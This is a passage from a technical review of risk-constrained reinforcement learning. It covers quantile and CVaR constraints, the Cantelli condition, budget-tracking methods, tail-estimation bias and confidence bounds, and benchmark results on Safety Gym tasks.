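The density is hard to estimate, but it is positive, so leaving it out changes the gradient's length but not its direction. The remaining term penalizes episodes whose cost is above a running estimate of VaR. The paper's printed formulas instead penalize the cheaper episodes, which would push the quantile up, so anyone implementing them should reverse the inequality. About a fraction α of episodes lies above VaR whatever the budget is, so the signal doesn't disappear when every episode is over budget or when none is.

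TQPO also changes the multiplier update. VaR can exceed a budget of 25 by as much as 175 but can fall below it by at most 25, so λ can rise much faster than it falls. The method makes increases smaller if most of the recent VaR estimates were over budget and decreases smaller if most were under. With its smoothing constant at 0.1, the step size is about 0.09 for an increase while all estimates are over budget, and close to 1 for a decrease just after VaR drops below budget. This helps an overcautious policy recover but lets an unsafe policy stay unsafe for longer. Li and colleagues report that TQPO met its quantile constraints with higher reward than earlier methods, but they define the quantile over the cost-to-go from all sampled states. If 10% of episodes have a single cost of 100 halfway through, only about 5% of sampled states have that cost ahead of them, so a limit on this quantile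 is weaker than a limit on the quantile of whole-episode cost.

### The Cantelli condition

Another approach is to limit the mean and standard deviation tightly enough that the chance constraint must hold. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of episode cost, with μ below d. Whenever C ≥ d, the quantity (C − μ + t)² is at least (d − μ + t)², for any t ≥ 0. Its mean is σ² + t², so by Markov's inequality

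P(C ≥ d) ≤ (σ² + t²)/(d − μ + t)²

The right-hand side is smallest at t = σ²/(d − μ), which gives Cantelli's inequality. Requiring the bound to be at most α and solving for d gives

μ + σ √((1 − α)/α) ≤ d

This has the same form as the Gaussian formulas, with a larger factor on σ:

| Tail fraction α | Gaussian VaR | Gaussian CVaR | Cantelli |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 1.755 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 2.05 | 2.42 | 7 |
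| 0.001 | 3.09 | 3.37 | 31.6 |

With a mean of 10, a budget of 25 and α = 0.1, the permitted standard deviation is 11.7 under Gaussian VaR, 8.5 under Gaussian CVaR and 5 under Cantelli. The Cantelli condition is stricter because it is valid for every distribution, and no looser condition based only on μ and σ is. It also guarantees CVaR ≤ d, so a designer who only wants a chance constraint ends up enforcing a stronger limit.

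Tangri and Calliess build this condition into CPO and call the result Canary. Its constraint is

(1/α − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)², together with μ ≤ d

The second part is needed because squaring removes the sign. A policy with μ = 100 and σ = 10 satisfies the first part at d = 25 and α = 0.1, since 900 is less than 5,625.

To predict how σ changes with the policy, Canary writes C², the square of the total cost, as a sum over steps. If y is the cost so far, a step with cost c adds c² + 2yc. For example, step costs of 3 and 4 add 9 and 16 + 24 = 40, for a total of 49, or 7². If the state includes y, a critic can learn this sum like any other cost. Each update then maximises estimated reward among nearby policies that satisfy both parts of the constraint. If no nearby policy does, Canary first brings the mean within budget and then reduces the violation of the other part.

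Tangri and Calliess bound how far one update can overshoot. The bound assumes exact estimates and contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor for cost. Their experiments use undiscounted cost, so γ = 1 and the bound is infinite. The evidence for Canary is therefore empirical. They ran 30 training runs per method with α = 0.02 on three tasks: a four-legged robot with a battery budget, a navigation task and a small grid of ice. The main results were:

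| Task and budget | Method | Episodes over budget | Runs that met the 2% limit | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery, 150 | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO with indicator cost | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CPO with CVaR | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Navigation, 100 | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO with indicator cost | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CPO with CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Ice, 5.5 | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
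| | CPO with indicator cost | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CPO with CVaR | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary was the most reliable of the three methods overall, though CPO with CVaR matched it on navigation. Canary also had the lowest reward on every task. On the battery task, the indicator method missed the limit by one percentage point and got two and a half times Canary's reward. The reward comparison would be more informative if the other methods' targets were first tightened until they also met the limit.

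On the battery and navigation tasks, no run satisfied the Cantelli condition, which required the budget to be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean cost. The budget was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean on the battery task and 5.0 on the navigation task, so Cantelli's inequality guaranteed only that the violation probabilities were at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The policies met the 2% limit because their actual cost distributions were far from the worst case. The distributions were also far from Gaussian, and on the battery task a Gaussian tail would have understated the violation probability by a factor of about two million.

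### Never exceeding the budget

As α approaches 0, the Cantelli factor grows without limit, so the condition rejects every policy whose cost varies at all, including one whose costs stay between 0 and 20 and therefore never exceed a budget of 25. At α = 0 the constraint is C ≤ d with probability 1, and the agent can check it directly by tracking the remaining budget. Because costs are never negative, an episode satisfies the constraint exactly when the remaining budget never drops below zero.

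*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the fraction of the budget left, z, to the state. It starts at 1 and falls by c/d at each step. While z is at least zero, the agent gets the usual reward. Once z drops below zero, the agent gets a fixed penalty n at every step instead. The method changes only the environment, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train in it without a cost critic or a multiplier.

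With an infinite penalty, any policy with a finite expected loss would stay within budget with probability 1, and the best such policy would solve the constrained problem. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values for finite penalties converge to the infinite-penalty value as n grows. No such policy exists if some rare event forces the cost above d whatever the agent does. The problem then has no solution at α = 0, although it may have one at α = 0.001.

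With a finite penalty, exceeding the budget can still increase the agent's return, especially late in an episode, because an agent that exceeds it with ten steps left incurs only ten penalties. Once z is negative, the penalty is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to limit further costs. The penalty that Jiang and colleagues use grows with the excess over d, so the agent still has a reason to limit them.

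On a pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues ran 100 test episodes for each of five training runs and found no budget violations, whether they applied the method to PPO, SAC or another standard algorithm. The corresponding Lagrangian methods and CPO exceeded the budget in some episodes. Zero violations in 500 episodes is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. On the more complex Safety Gym navigation tasks, a few episodes exceeded the budget. Tetteh and Fleming tried four versions of the idea on a similar task in 2026, and none brought the tail within budget.

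Raising the penalty alone doesn't fix this. On a double pendulum, increasing n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of violations, but values of 10,000 and above caused some to return, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. Removing z from the state while keeping the penalty made the policy leave much of its budget unused and perform the task worse. Including z in the state also lets the designer vary the starting budget during training. A single policy trained on budgets between 5 and 100 could then follow whichever budget it was given at test time.

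## Bias and variance in tail estimates

Every method that limits a tail must estimate that tail from few episodes. Of n episodes, only about αn fall in the worst α fraction, so 100 episodes at α = 0.1 leave about ten to average. A disaster with probability 0.001 per episode has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 episodes, and it takes about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

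Estimates can be wrong because of variance, the scatter from one sample to the next, or bias, the error that remains on average. More episodes reduce variance. Bias can come from how the critic learns or how the policy uses its predictions.

### Sampling error

The threshold formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev gives the approximate standard error of CVaR. At its minimum, a small error in the threshold hardly changes the result, so the estimate behaves like an average of VaR + (C − VaR)⁺/α over the n episodes. For a continuous distribution, this gives

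standard error ≈ √{ [s² + (1 − α)(CVaR − VaR)²] / (αn) }

where s is the standard deviation of cost within the tail. *Variance of the CTE Estimator* (CTE, conditional tail expectation, is another name for CVaR) develops a simple large-sample formula for the variance and reports that it also works well for samples of finite size.

Suppose episode cost is exponentially distributed with a mean of 7. At α = 0.1, VaR is 16.1 and CVaR is 23.1, within a budget of 25. With 100 episodes, the standard error is 0.7 for the mean but 3.1 for CVaR, so the CVaR estimate would exceed the budget in about a quarter of such evaluations, even though the policy is safe. Reducing the CVaR standard error to 1 takes about 930 episodes. At α = 0.01, the CVaR standard error with 100 episodes is 9.9.

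The sample estimate is also slightly too low on average, because the threshold that minimises the formula is fitted to the same episodes that are then averaged. In this example, the average estimate from 100 episodes is 22.8 instead of 23.1. The bias is larger in small samples. In one of their constraint families, Tetteh and Fleming updated the multiplier using the ten most recent training episodes, and one version used CVaR at α = 0.1. The CVaR of ten episodes at that level is the highest cost among them. For the exponential policy, this highest cost averages 20.5, with a standard deviation of 8.7.

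### Confidence bounds

A confidence bound replaces "the estimate is 23" with "the true CVaR is at most x, with 95% confidence". *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) credits Brown with the first such bounds, in 2007. Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller published another in 2019. It starts from a standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of sampled episodes that cost k or less exceeds the true share by at most

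ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

for every k at once. To get an upper bound on CVaR, take a fraction ε of the probability away from the cheapest episodes, give it the highest possible cost b, and compute the CVaR of the result.

The bound depends heavily on b. The 2019 paper claimed that its upper bound did not depend on b, but Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. The bound requires an upper limit on cost, b, but not a lower one. In a 1,000-step episode with a cost of at most 1 per step, b is 1,000. The table shows the 95% bound on CVaR at α = 0.1 in the most favorable case, when every sampled episode has zero cost.

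| Episodes, all with zero cost | ε | Bound on CVaR | Bound from an exact count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.122 | 1,000 | 295 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 387 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 122 | 3 |

With 100 episodes, ε is larger than α, so the pessimistic distribution assigns the maximum cost to the whole tail and the bound is useless. Lowering the bound to 25 would take about 240,000 episodes without a violation. The last column instead bounds the probability that an episode has any cost and assumes that every such episode costs 1,000. This bound reaches 25 with only 1,200 zero-cost episodes. Much of the general bound's looseness therefore comes from covering every cost level at once, but the exact count is this simple only when the sample contains no costs.

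Brown's upper bound grows more slowly as α shrinks, as 1/√α instead of 1/α. But it requires a continuous, bounded cost, which excludes counts of violations. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* describes the 2019 bound as very sharp in practice despite its worse dependence on α. When no maximum cost is known, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) assumes a limit on a moment of the cost distribution and truncates extreme observations. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) derives more general bounds, which include the 2019 ones as a special case, for problems in which the agent sees only part of the state. These bounds also allow samples from a substitute distribution if there is a known limit on how far it differs from the real one, which would suit a simplified simulator.

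Such bounds assume the policy was chosen before sampling. A designer who tests ten saved policies and keeps the one with the lowest estimated CVaR has probably picked one whose estimate is too low by chance, and needs fresh episodes to evaluate it.

### Bootstrapping bias and the TD(λ) target

A critic can learn from far more than αn data points, because every recorded step gives it a training target. However, bootstrapping biases these targets. A one-step target is the observed cost plus the critic's own prediction for the next state, so it includes any error in that prediction. If a collision has a cost of 50 and an untrained critic predicts zero everywhere, the first update corrects only the prediction for the step on which the collision happened. Later updates extend the correction back through the episode one step at a time.

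Kim and colleagues reduce this bias in SDAC by using longer targets. An n-step target adds up n observed costs before turning to the critic:

Zₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = cₜ + γcₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹cₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿZ(sₜ₊ₙ, a′)

where the current policy picks a′. The critic's error now has a weight of γⁿ, which at γ = 0.99 is 0.99 for one step and 0.37 for 100. But the target depends on more of the accidents of a single recorded episode, so its variance is higher.

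TD(λ) uses a weighted average of the n-step targets for all n instead of choosing one. Its trace decay λ, a number between 0 and 1, appears as ω below to avoid confusion with the Lagrange multiplier. The n-step target has weight (1 − ω)ωⁿ⁻¹. Setting ω = 0 leaves only the one-step target, and as ω approaches 1 the average relies almost entirely on observed costs.

Older policies produced the recorded actions, so the longer targets also need importance weights. An n-step target involves n − 1 actions after the first, and each of these multiplies the target's weight by π(a|s)/μ(a|s), where π is the current policy and μ is the policy that collected the data. The first action needs no ratio because it is an input to the critic.

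SDAC builds the mixture backwards from the end of a recorded sequence:

1. For the last step, it uses the one-step target.
2. Moving one step back, it takes the target distribution it has just built, multiplies every outcome by γ and adds the current step's cost.
3. It mixes this with the one-step target for the current step. The one-step target has a weight of 1 − ω. The other part has a weight of ω times the importance ratio, times the total weight carried back from the later step.
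4. It sorts the outcomes, adds up their weights to get a distribution function, and reads off a fixed number of quantiles. This projection keeps memory use constant. SDAC uses more quantiles here than the critic has outputs, to lose less information.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches the start.

For example, let ω = 0.8 and ignore discounting. The current step costs 1 and the critic predicts no further cost, so the one-step target puts all its probability on 1. The target built for the next step is an even mix of 0 and 50, which becomes 1 and 51 once the current cost is added. With an importance ratio of 1 and a carried weight of 1, the mixture gives a cost of 51 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the current policy is a quarter as likely to take the recorded action as the policy that collected the data, both targets have a weight of 0.2 before normalization, and the probability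 falls to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Kim and colleagues prove that repeated exact backups of this kind converge to the true distribution. In the theorem, the backup averages over all recorded paths and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The printed algorithm is not equivalent, because it rescales each path's target separately and returns no weights. Suppose the old policies chose a zero-cost action and an action with a cost of 50 equally often, and the current policy takes the costly one 10% of the time. Even if the critic starts with the correct distribution, separate rescaling at ω = 0.8 produces targets that give the cost of 50 an average probability of 26%. The error is small if the data come from policies close to the current one. Separate rescaling overstates risk when the older policies were riskier and understates it when they were safer.

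Kim and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true distributions in a two-state toy problem with random rewards. They reported standard deviations over the last five measurements.

| Trace decay ω | After 5 iterations | After 25 iterations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.81 (0.17) | 2.84 (0.07) |
| 0.5 | 4.62 (0.19) | 2.06 (0.07) |
| 0.9 | 4.14 (0.46) | 0.92 (0.02) |
| 1 | 2.89 (0.77) | 1.11 (0.48) |

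Estimates from observed returns alone (ω = 1) were the most accurate after 5 iterations, but ω = 0.9 was more accurate after 25. The results for ω = 1 were the noisiest at both points. On a simulated navigation task, a larger ω reduced both constraint violations and the score. Kim and colleagues attribute the fewer violations to lower bias and the lower score to higher variance. A more cautious policy would also produce both effects. The navigation test doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it did not compare the critic's estimates with measured tail costs.

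### Old data

Importance ratios add variance because they are multiplied together along a sequence. Twenty ratios of 1.2 give a weight of 38, and twenty of 0.8 give 0.01, so a few sequences can dominate a batch. For the policy update, SDAC avoids ratios by drawing new actions from the candidate policy and using the critic's predictions for those actions. On simulated locomotion tasks, this outperformed a mathematically equivalent objective with ratios, and Kim and colleagues infer that the ratios' variance caused the difference.

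One-step targets don't need ratios either, so WCSAC can reuse old steps. But the old data still determine where the critic is accurate. If earlier policies rarely entered a narrow passage, the critic is trained on few examples from it and even fewer of the rare bad outcomes there. A policy that starts using the passage then depends on the critic's least reliable predictions.

### Biases from quantile regression

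The quantile Huber loss, which *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* and many other implementations use, also introduces bias. With the plain quantile loss, each target contributes a gradient that depends on whether the target is above or below the prediction, but not on how far away it is. The Huber version does this only for errors larger than a threshold κ, often 1. For smaller errors, the gradient is proportional to the error, so the final prediction depends on how far away the targets are as well as how many lie on each side.

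If cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and κ = 1, every error is in the proportional range. The loss then pulls the prediction at level 0.9 towards the middle of the distribution, from 0.9 to 0.75, and lowers the estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 from 0.95 to about 0.82.

For a single regression, the error is at most κ, which is negligible if costs are in the hundreds. It matters more for discounted costs, because discounting can shrink an episode budget of 25 to 2.5. Bootstrapping also lets errors accumulate. If each backup multiplies the existing error by γ and adds up to κ, the total can reach κ/(1 − γ) in the worst case, or 100κ at γ = 0.99. A designer can easily avoid this risk by making κ small relative to the spread of costs or by using the plain loss.

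Quantile crossing, where a higher quantile level gets a lower prediction, makes the CVaR estimate ambiguous. Suppose a critic has 20 outputs and predicts 45, 40 and 30 for the top three levels, in ascending order of level. At α = 0.1, the outputs for the two highest levels average 35, but the two highest predictions average 42.5. Averaging the highest predictions never gives a lower estimate than averaging the outputs for the highest levels, but it can overestimate CVaR because it selects outputs with upward errors.

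### Optimising against an inaccurate critic

An unbiased critic can still lead to biased decisions, because an actor that minimises estimated risk selects for underestimated risk as much as for low risk. Suppose ten actions have equal rewards and a true CVaR of 20 each, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the ten estimates is 12.3 on average. The actor picks that action and appears to satisfy a budget of 15, although all ten actions exceed it.

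Tail constraints make this worse because tail estimates are noisier. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* proves that the error in CVaR is at most the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles divided by √α. A root-mean-square quantile error of 1 can therefore become a CVaR error of up to 3.2 at α = 0.1 and 10 at α = 0.01. The bound holds for each action separately and depends on that action's own quantile error, which nobody can measure during training. The actor can still favor the actions whose cost CVaR is most underestimated.

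When the critic underestimates an action's cost, the agent normally corrects the error by taking the action and incurring the cost. But an action that causes a disaster once in 1,000 uses can be taken hundreds of times without one, and each uneventful use reinforces the low estimate. If the multiplier also depends on the critic, it falls in the meantime. Updating the multiplier from measured episode costs, as SL-SAC does, stops the critic's underestimate from lowering it once bad episodes occur, but the actor still ranks actions by the critic's predictions.

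A conservative loss counters the selection effect by raising the predicted cost of actions that the policy favors and the data do not support. It adds the term

k (E_data[Q] − E_policy[Q])

to the critic's loss, where Q is predicted cost, the first average is over recorded actions and the second over actions from the current policy. In the simplest case, with half the squared error as the loss and a separate prediction for every action, this shifts each prediction by k(π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1). An action that the policy chooses 40% of the time but that makes up 10% of the data gains 3k. One with these percentages reversed loses 0.75k, so its cost may now be too low. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the shift is never negative.

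Under the plain quantile loss, the same penalty term shifts a prediction's target level from u to u + k(π/μ − 1). For the 95% quantile and a probability ratio π/μ of 4, the target level reaches 100% at k = 0.017. For larger k, no finite prediction minimises the loss and the output keeps rising, so the designer has to cap the outputs or the penalty.

Conservatism reduces reward. The constant k is not directly tied to the probability of harm, so the same value may be too small for a dangerous action and too large for a harmless one. A penalty on actions missing from the data also discourages the agent from trying them, so overestimated costs go uncorrected.

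Training an ensemble of critics reduces the noise itself. OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's variant of ORAC, has three cost critics and penalizes the target policy by the average of their CVaR estimates. If the three critics' errors were independent, averaging would cut the standard deviation in the earlier example from 5 to 2.9, and the lowest of the ten estimates would average 15.6 instead of 12.3. In practice the critics learn from the same data, so they share many errors, which averaging does not remove. A more pessimistic design adds a multiple of the critics' disagreement to the average, but this penalizes unfamiliar actions even when they are safe.

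Ensembles multiply computation, and methods that keep their members different can make the estimates worse. SL-SAC trains several reward critics and adds random noise to their weight updates to encourage diversity. Applying the same noisy updates to the cost critic made quantile regression unstable and the CVaR estimates inaccurate, and the policy violated the constraint. SL-SAC therefore uses a single cost critic with a standard optimiser.

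### Oversampling costly steps

A random batch of steps may contain few violations, so some methods sample high-cost steps more often. In OQ-SAC, a quarter of each critic batch comes from the 10% of stored steps with the highest immediate cost. If the rest of the batch is drawn at random from all stored steps, these high-cost steps make up 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 32.5% of the training data, 3.25 times their share of the stored steps. The other steps appear at 0.75 times their share.

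This is harmless where the state and action fully determine what happens, since the critic then sees the same outcome more often. Where the outcome is random, it changes the distribution that the critic learns. Suppose an action causes a collision 5% of the time. Oversampling multiplies collisions by 3.25 and uneventful outcomes by 0.75, so the critic learns a probability of

0.05 × 3.25/(0.05 × 3.25 + 0.95 × 0.75) = 19%

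With α = 0.1 and a collision cost of 50, oversampling costly steps raises the estimated CVaR from 25 to 50. Weighting each step's loss by the inverse of its sampling factor (a weight of 0.31 for costly steps and 1.33 for the others) restores the correct distribution. Tetteh and Fleming don't mention such weights when they describe the sampling rule. Without them, the estimate is pessimistic, which may be welcome, but the penalty is no longer the CVaR at the stated α, and its size varies from state to state.

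Choosing steps by their immediate cost also misses the earlier decisions that lead to that cost. If a robot takes a wrong turn at step 100 and hits something at step 130, the rule oversamples the collision but not the turn. Sampling by the cost of the rest of the episode would include both, but it would introduce a larger distortion because it selects directly on the outcome that the critic predicts.

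### Extreme-value methods

Another way to get more from a small sample is to assume a shape for the tail. Extreme value theory supplies one. As *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) explains, once a cost has exceeded a high threshold u, the generalized Pareto distribution approximates the amount of the excess:

P(C − u > z | C > u) ≈ (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

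Here σ sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes an exponential tail, a positive ξ gives a heavier one, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a maximum cost. The method, known as peaks over threshold, uses all the episodes above u to fit ξ and σ, then extrapolates to much smaller tail fractions. If a share p of episodes exceeds u, then for α below p

VaR = u + (σ/ξ)[(p/α)^ξ − 1]

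CVaR = VaR + [σ + ξ(VaR − u)]/(1 − ξ)

Take 1,000 episodes, of which 100 cost more than u = 20, and let the fitted scale be σ = 8. An ordinary sample estimate of CVaR at α = 0.001 is just the cost of the single worst episode. The fitted tail uses 100 episodes, but the answer depends heavily on ξ:

| Shape ξ | VaR at α = 0.001 | CVaR at α = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 67 | 81 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 145 |
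| 0.5 | 164 | 324 |

With 100 excesses, a maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.13 when the true value is 0.3, so all three rows are plausible. Errors in σ partly offset errors in ξ, but the range remains wide. Lowering u reduces the variance by adding data, but it also adds bias because the Pareto form holds only in the limit of high thresholds. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) proposes a correction for this bias.

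Several recent papers use the method to train policies. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) fits the Pareto tail by maximum likelihood to a critic's distribution for each state and action. The tail is extrapolated from the critic's predictions, so errors in those predictions carry over to the tail. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) introduces a policy-gradient algorithm, POTPG, and reports that it outperformed common methods that use the raw sample.

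In October 2026, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, extended the approach to neural-network policies. They fit the tail by the method of moments, which calculates the parameters from the mean m and standard deviation s of the excesses:

ξ = ½(1 − m²/s²), σ = ½m(1 + m²/s²)

These formulas are smooth functions of the costs, so standard software can differentiate the estimated CVaR with respect to the policy while holding the threshold fixed. The first formula always gives a ξ below 0.5, so it understates the heaviest tails. In a test on hedging a financial position, policies trained this way had lower losses in extreme scenarios than policies trained on sample CVaR, at every training sample size, and behaved much like them under normal conditions.

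The method suits hedging because market losses vary continuously and a crash is a larger version of an ordinary fall. The theory assumes this kind of regularity, as well as independent episodes from a fixed policy. It also requires ξ to be below 1 for CVaR to be finite. A robot's costs may not be this regular. For example, episodes costing between 20 and 40 may all involve brief contact with a hazard, while one episode in 1,000 costs 500 because the robot gets stuck. A fit to the brief contacts can't be used to estimate how often the robot gets stuck or what the cost is when it does.

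### Randomness and ignorance

The most serious problem is a catastrophe that never appears in the data. A distributional critic models randomness in the world but not the uncertainty that comes from limited data. Suppose an agent has tried one action 10,000 times and another five times, and neither has ever caused harm. A critic that fits the data perfectly predicts zero cost at every quantile for both. But the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of harm is 0.03% for the first action and 45% for the second. If harm costs 500, CVaR at α = 0.1 could be as high as 1.5 for the first and 500 for the second.

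Ensembles can distinguish the two cases to some extent. Critics with different starting weights tend to make similar predictions where they have plenty of data and different ones where they have little, so disagreement is a rough measure of uncertainty from limited data. But it does not measure the probability of harm. All the critics are trained on zero observed cost in both cases, and if the second action resembles familiar safe ones, they will probably all predict zero for it too. Larger ensembles do not help, because every member has the same gap in its data.

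The gap can exist even for the well-tested action. Ten thousand harmless trials are compatible with a failure rate of one in 5,000, and if the state gives no warning of the failure, the critics have no data that would make them disagree. Outside knowledge can fill the gap. If engineers know that a brake fails in one episode out of 10,000, they can make it fail far more often in a simulator and correct for this with importance weights. The critic then sees frequent failures and still learns their true probability. The learned tail still omits failures that nobody has put into the simulator, so a policy can satisfy its CVaR constraint by a wide margin and remain exposed to them.

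## Measured results of mean and tail constraints

Most tests of tail constraints use Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from 2019, or its successor Safety-Gymnasium. In the navigation tasks, a simple robot drives to a goal (Goal), presses the right one of several buttons (Button) or pushes a box to a target (Push). The number in a name such as PointGoal1 gives the difficulty. Entering a hazard, hitting an obstacle or pressing the wrong button typically adds a cost of 1 per step. Safety-Gymnasium also has running tasks with a speed limit for robots such as HalfCheetah and Ant. Papers that use these tasks usually report only mean reward and mean cost, so they may not measure tail cost even when the method is trained to limit it.

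### Early results: WCSAC and SDAC

In 2021, Yang and colleagues tested the Gaussian version of WCSAC on StaticEnv, a simple navigation task in which the goal and the hazard never move. The budget was 15 per episode, and episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. They trained each method in three runs of 3 million steps and pooled 100 test episodes from each run.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
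| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC, no constraint | 0.97 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 58.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on mean cost, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged more than nine times the budget and accounted for nearly all of its total cost. Its tail was worse than that of SAC without a constraint. WCSAC at α = 0.1 brought the tail within budget with a modest loss of reward (a random policy scored −20.1).

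At α = 0.9, WCSAC is almost risk-neutral because it adds only 0.195 standard deviations to the mean. Yet it had twice the reward of SAC-Lagrangian, less than a third of the mean cost and less than a quarter of the tail cost. Something other than tail weighting may therefore explain much of WCSAC's improvement. Chance is one possible explanation, because there were only three training runs and a single bad run could have supplied all 30 of SAC-Lagrangian's worst episodes.

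Kim and colleagues tested SDAC on four Safety Gym tasks, with five runs per method. At α = 0.25, SDAC met its constraint on every task. The next-best method exceeded the budget in 1.78 times as many episodes during training. SDAC's reward was in the middle of the range or higher. On the task where a car presses buttons, the risk-neutral version (α = 1) missed its constraint, while the α = 0.25 version had the fewest violations and the highest reward of any method.

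Their main results give the average cost per step and the number of violations, but not the CVaR of episode cost. The number of violations doesn't reflect how large they are. The count also covers all of training, so a method that becomes safe early can score well even if its final policy has a heavy tail.

### ORAC and SL-SAC

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* does report tail cost, from ten training runs per method and 100 test episodes per run. It shortens episodes to 400 steps and sets the budget at 10, which is the same budget per step as 25 over 1,000 steps. These are the results when WCSAC and ORAC constrain CVaR at α = 0.25:

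| Task | Method | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 |
| | WCSAC | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| | ORAC | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| | WCSAC | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| | ORAC | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

On PointGoal1, ORAC had a third of SAC-Lagrangian's tail cost and 7% less reward. Its tail cost averaged 10.0 with a standard deviation of 2.9 across runs, so some runs must have exceeded the budget. On PointButton1, ORAC had 23% less reward than SAC-Lagrangian and still exceeded the tail limit. SAC-Lagrangian also exceeded its limit on mean cost in both tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much reward an agent loses under a tail constraint compared with a mean constraint that is met.

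The differences between ORAC and WCSAC are small compared with the variation between runs. ORAC's optimistic exploration helped more clearly in GuardedMaze, the grid world with a short risky route and a long safe one. With a 15% chance of a guard, WCSAC found the safe route in six of ten runs and ORAC in all ten. With a 10% chance, WCSAC found it in three and ORAC in eight.

A third test used CityLearn, a simulation in which the agent manages a building's energy through random power cuts. With a budget of 720 and α = 0.05, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 773 and a CVaR of 861, while ORAC had a mean of 630 and a CVaR of 703. ORAC's reward was much worse, at −1,299 compared with −606. For both methods CVaR was about 12% above the mean, so the tail constraint lowered costs overall without making the tail lighter relative to the mean. An expected-cost limit of about 645 might have had the same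 effect.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* reports only mean cost in its main results, although its method, SL-SAC, trains on CVaR. SL-SAC kept mean cost within the budget of 25 on all ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks and had the lowest mean cost on seven, counting one tie with WCSAC. In a driving simulator with a much stricter budget of 0.1, every method exceeded the budget.

These means leave the tail largely unknown. On the Hopper task, SL-SAC had a mean cost of 12.5 with a reported spread of 23.4. Because costs are never negative, a standard deviation that large means at least one episode had a cost of 47 or more, whether the spread is across runs or episodes.

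### Heavy tails in navigation

The most detailed measurements of the tail come from Tetteh and Fleming's October 2026 preprint. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, with a new layout each time and no added randomness in the actions. The budget was 25. They started with five algorithms that limit expected cost: CPO, FOCOPS (a simpler relative of CPO), and Lagrangian versions of SAC, PPO and TRPO (a trust-region method).

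| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
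| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, though the highest figure comes from a single training run. Only CPO on PointGoal1 kept its mean cost within the budget of 25. In the other eight rows, the algorithms failed to meet their own constraint on mean cost, which is a different problem from meeting that constraint while the worst episodes far exceed the budget.

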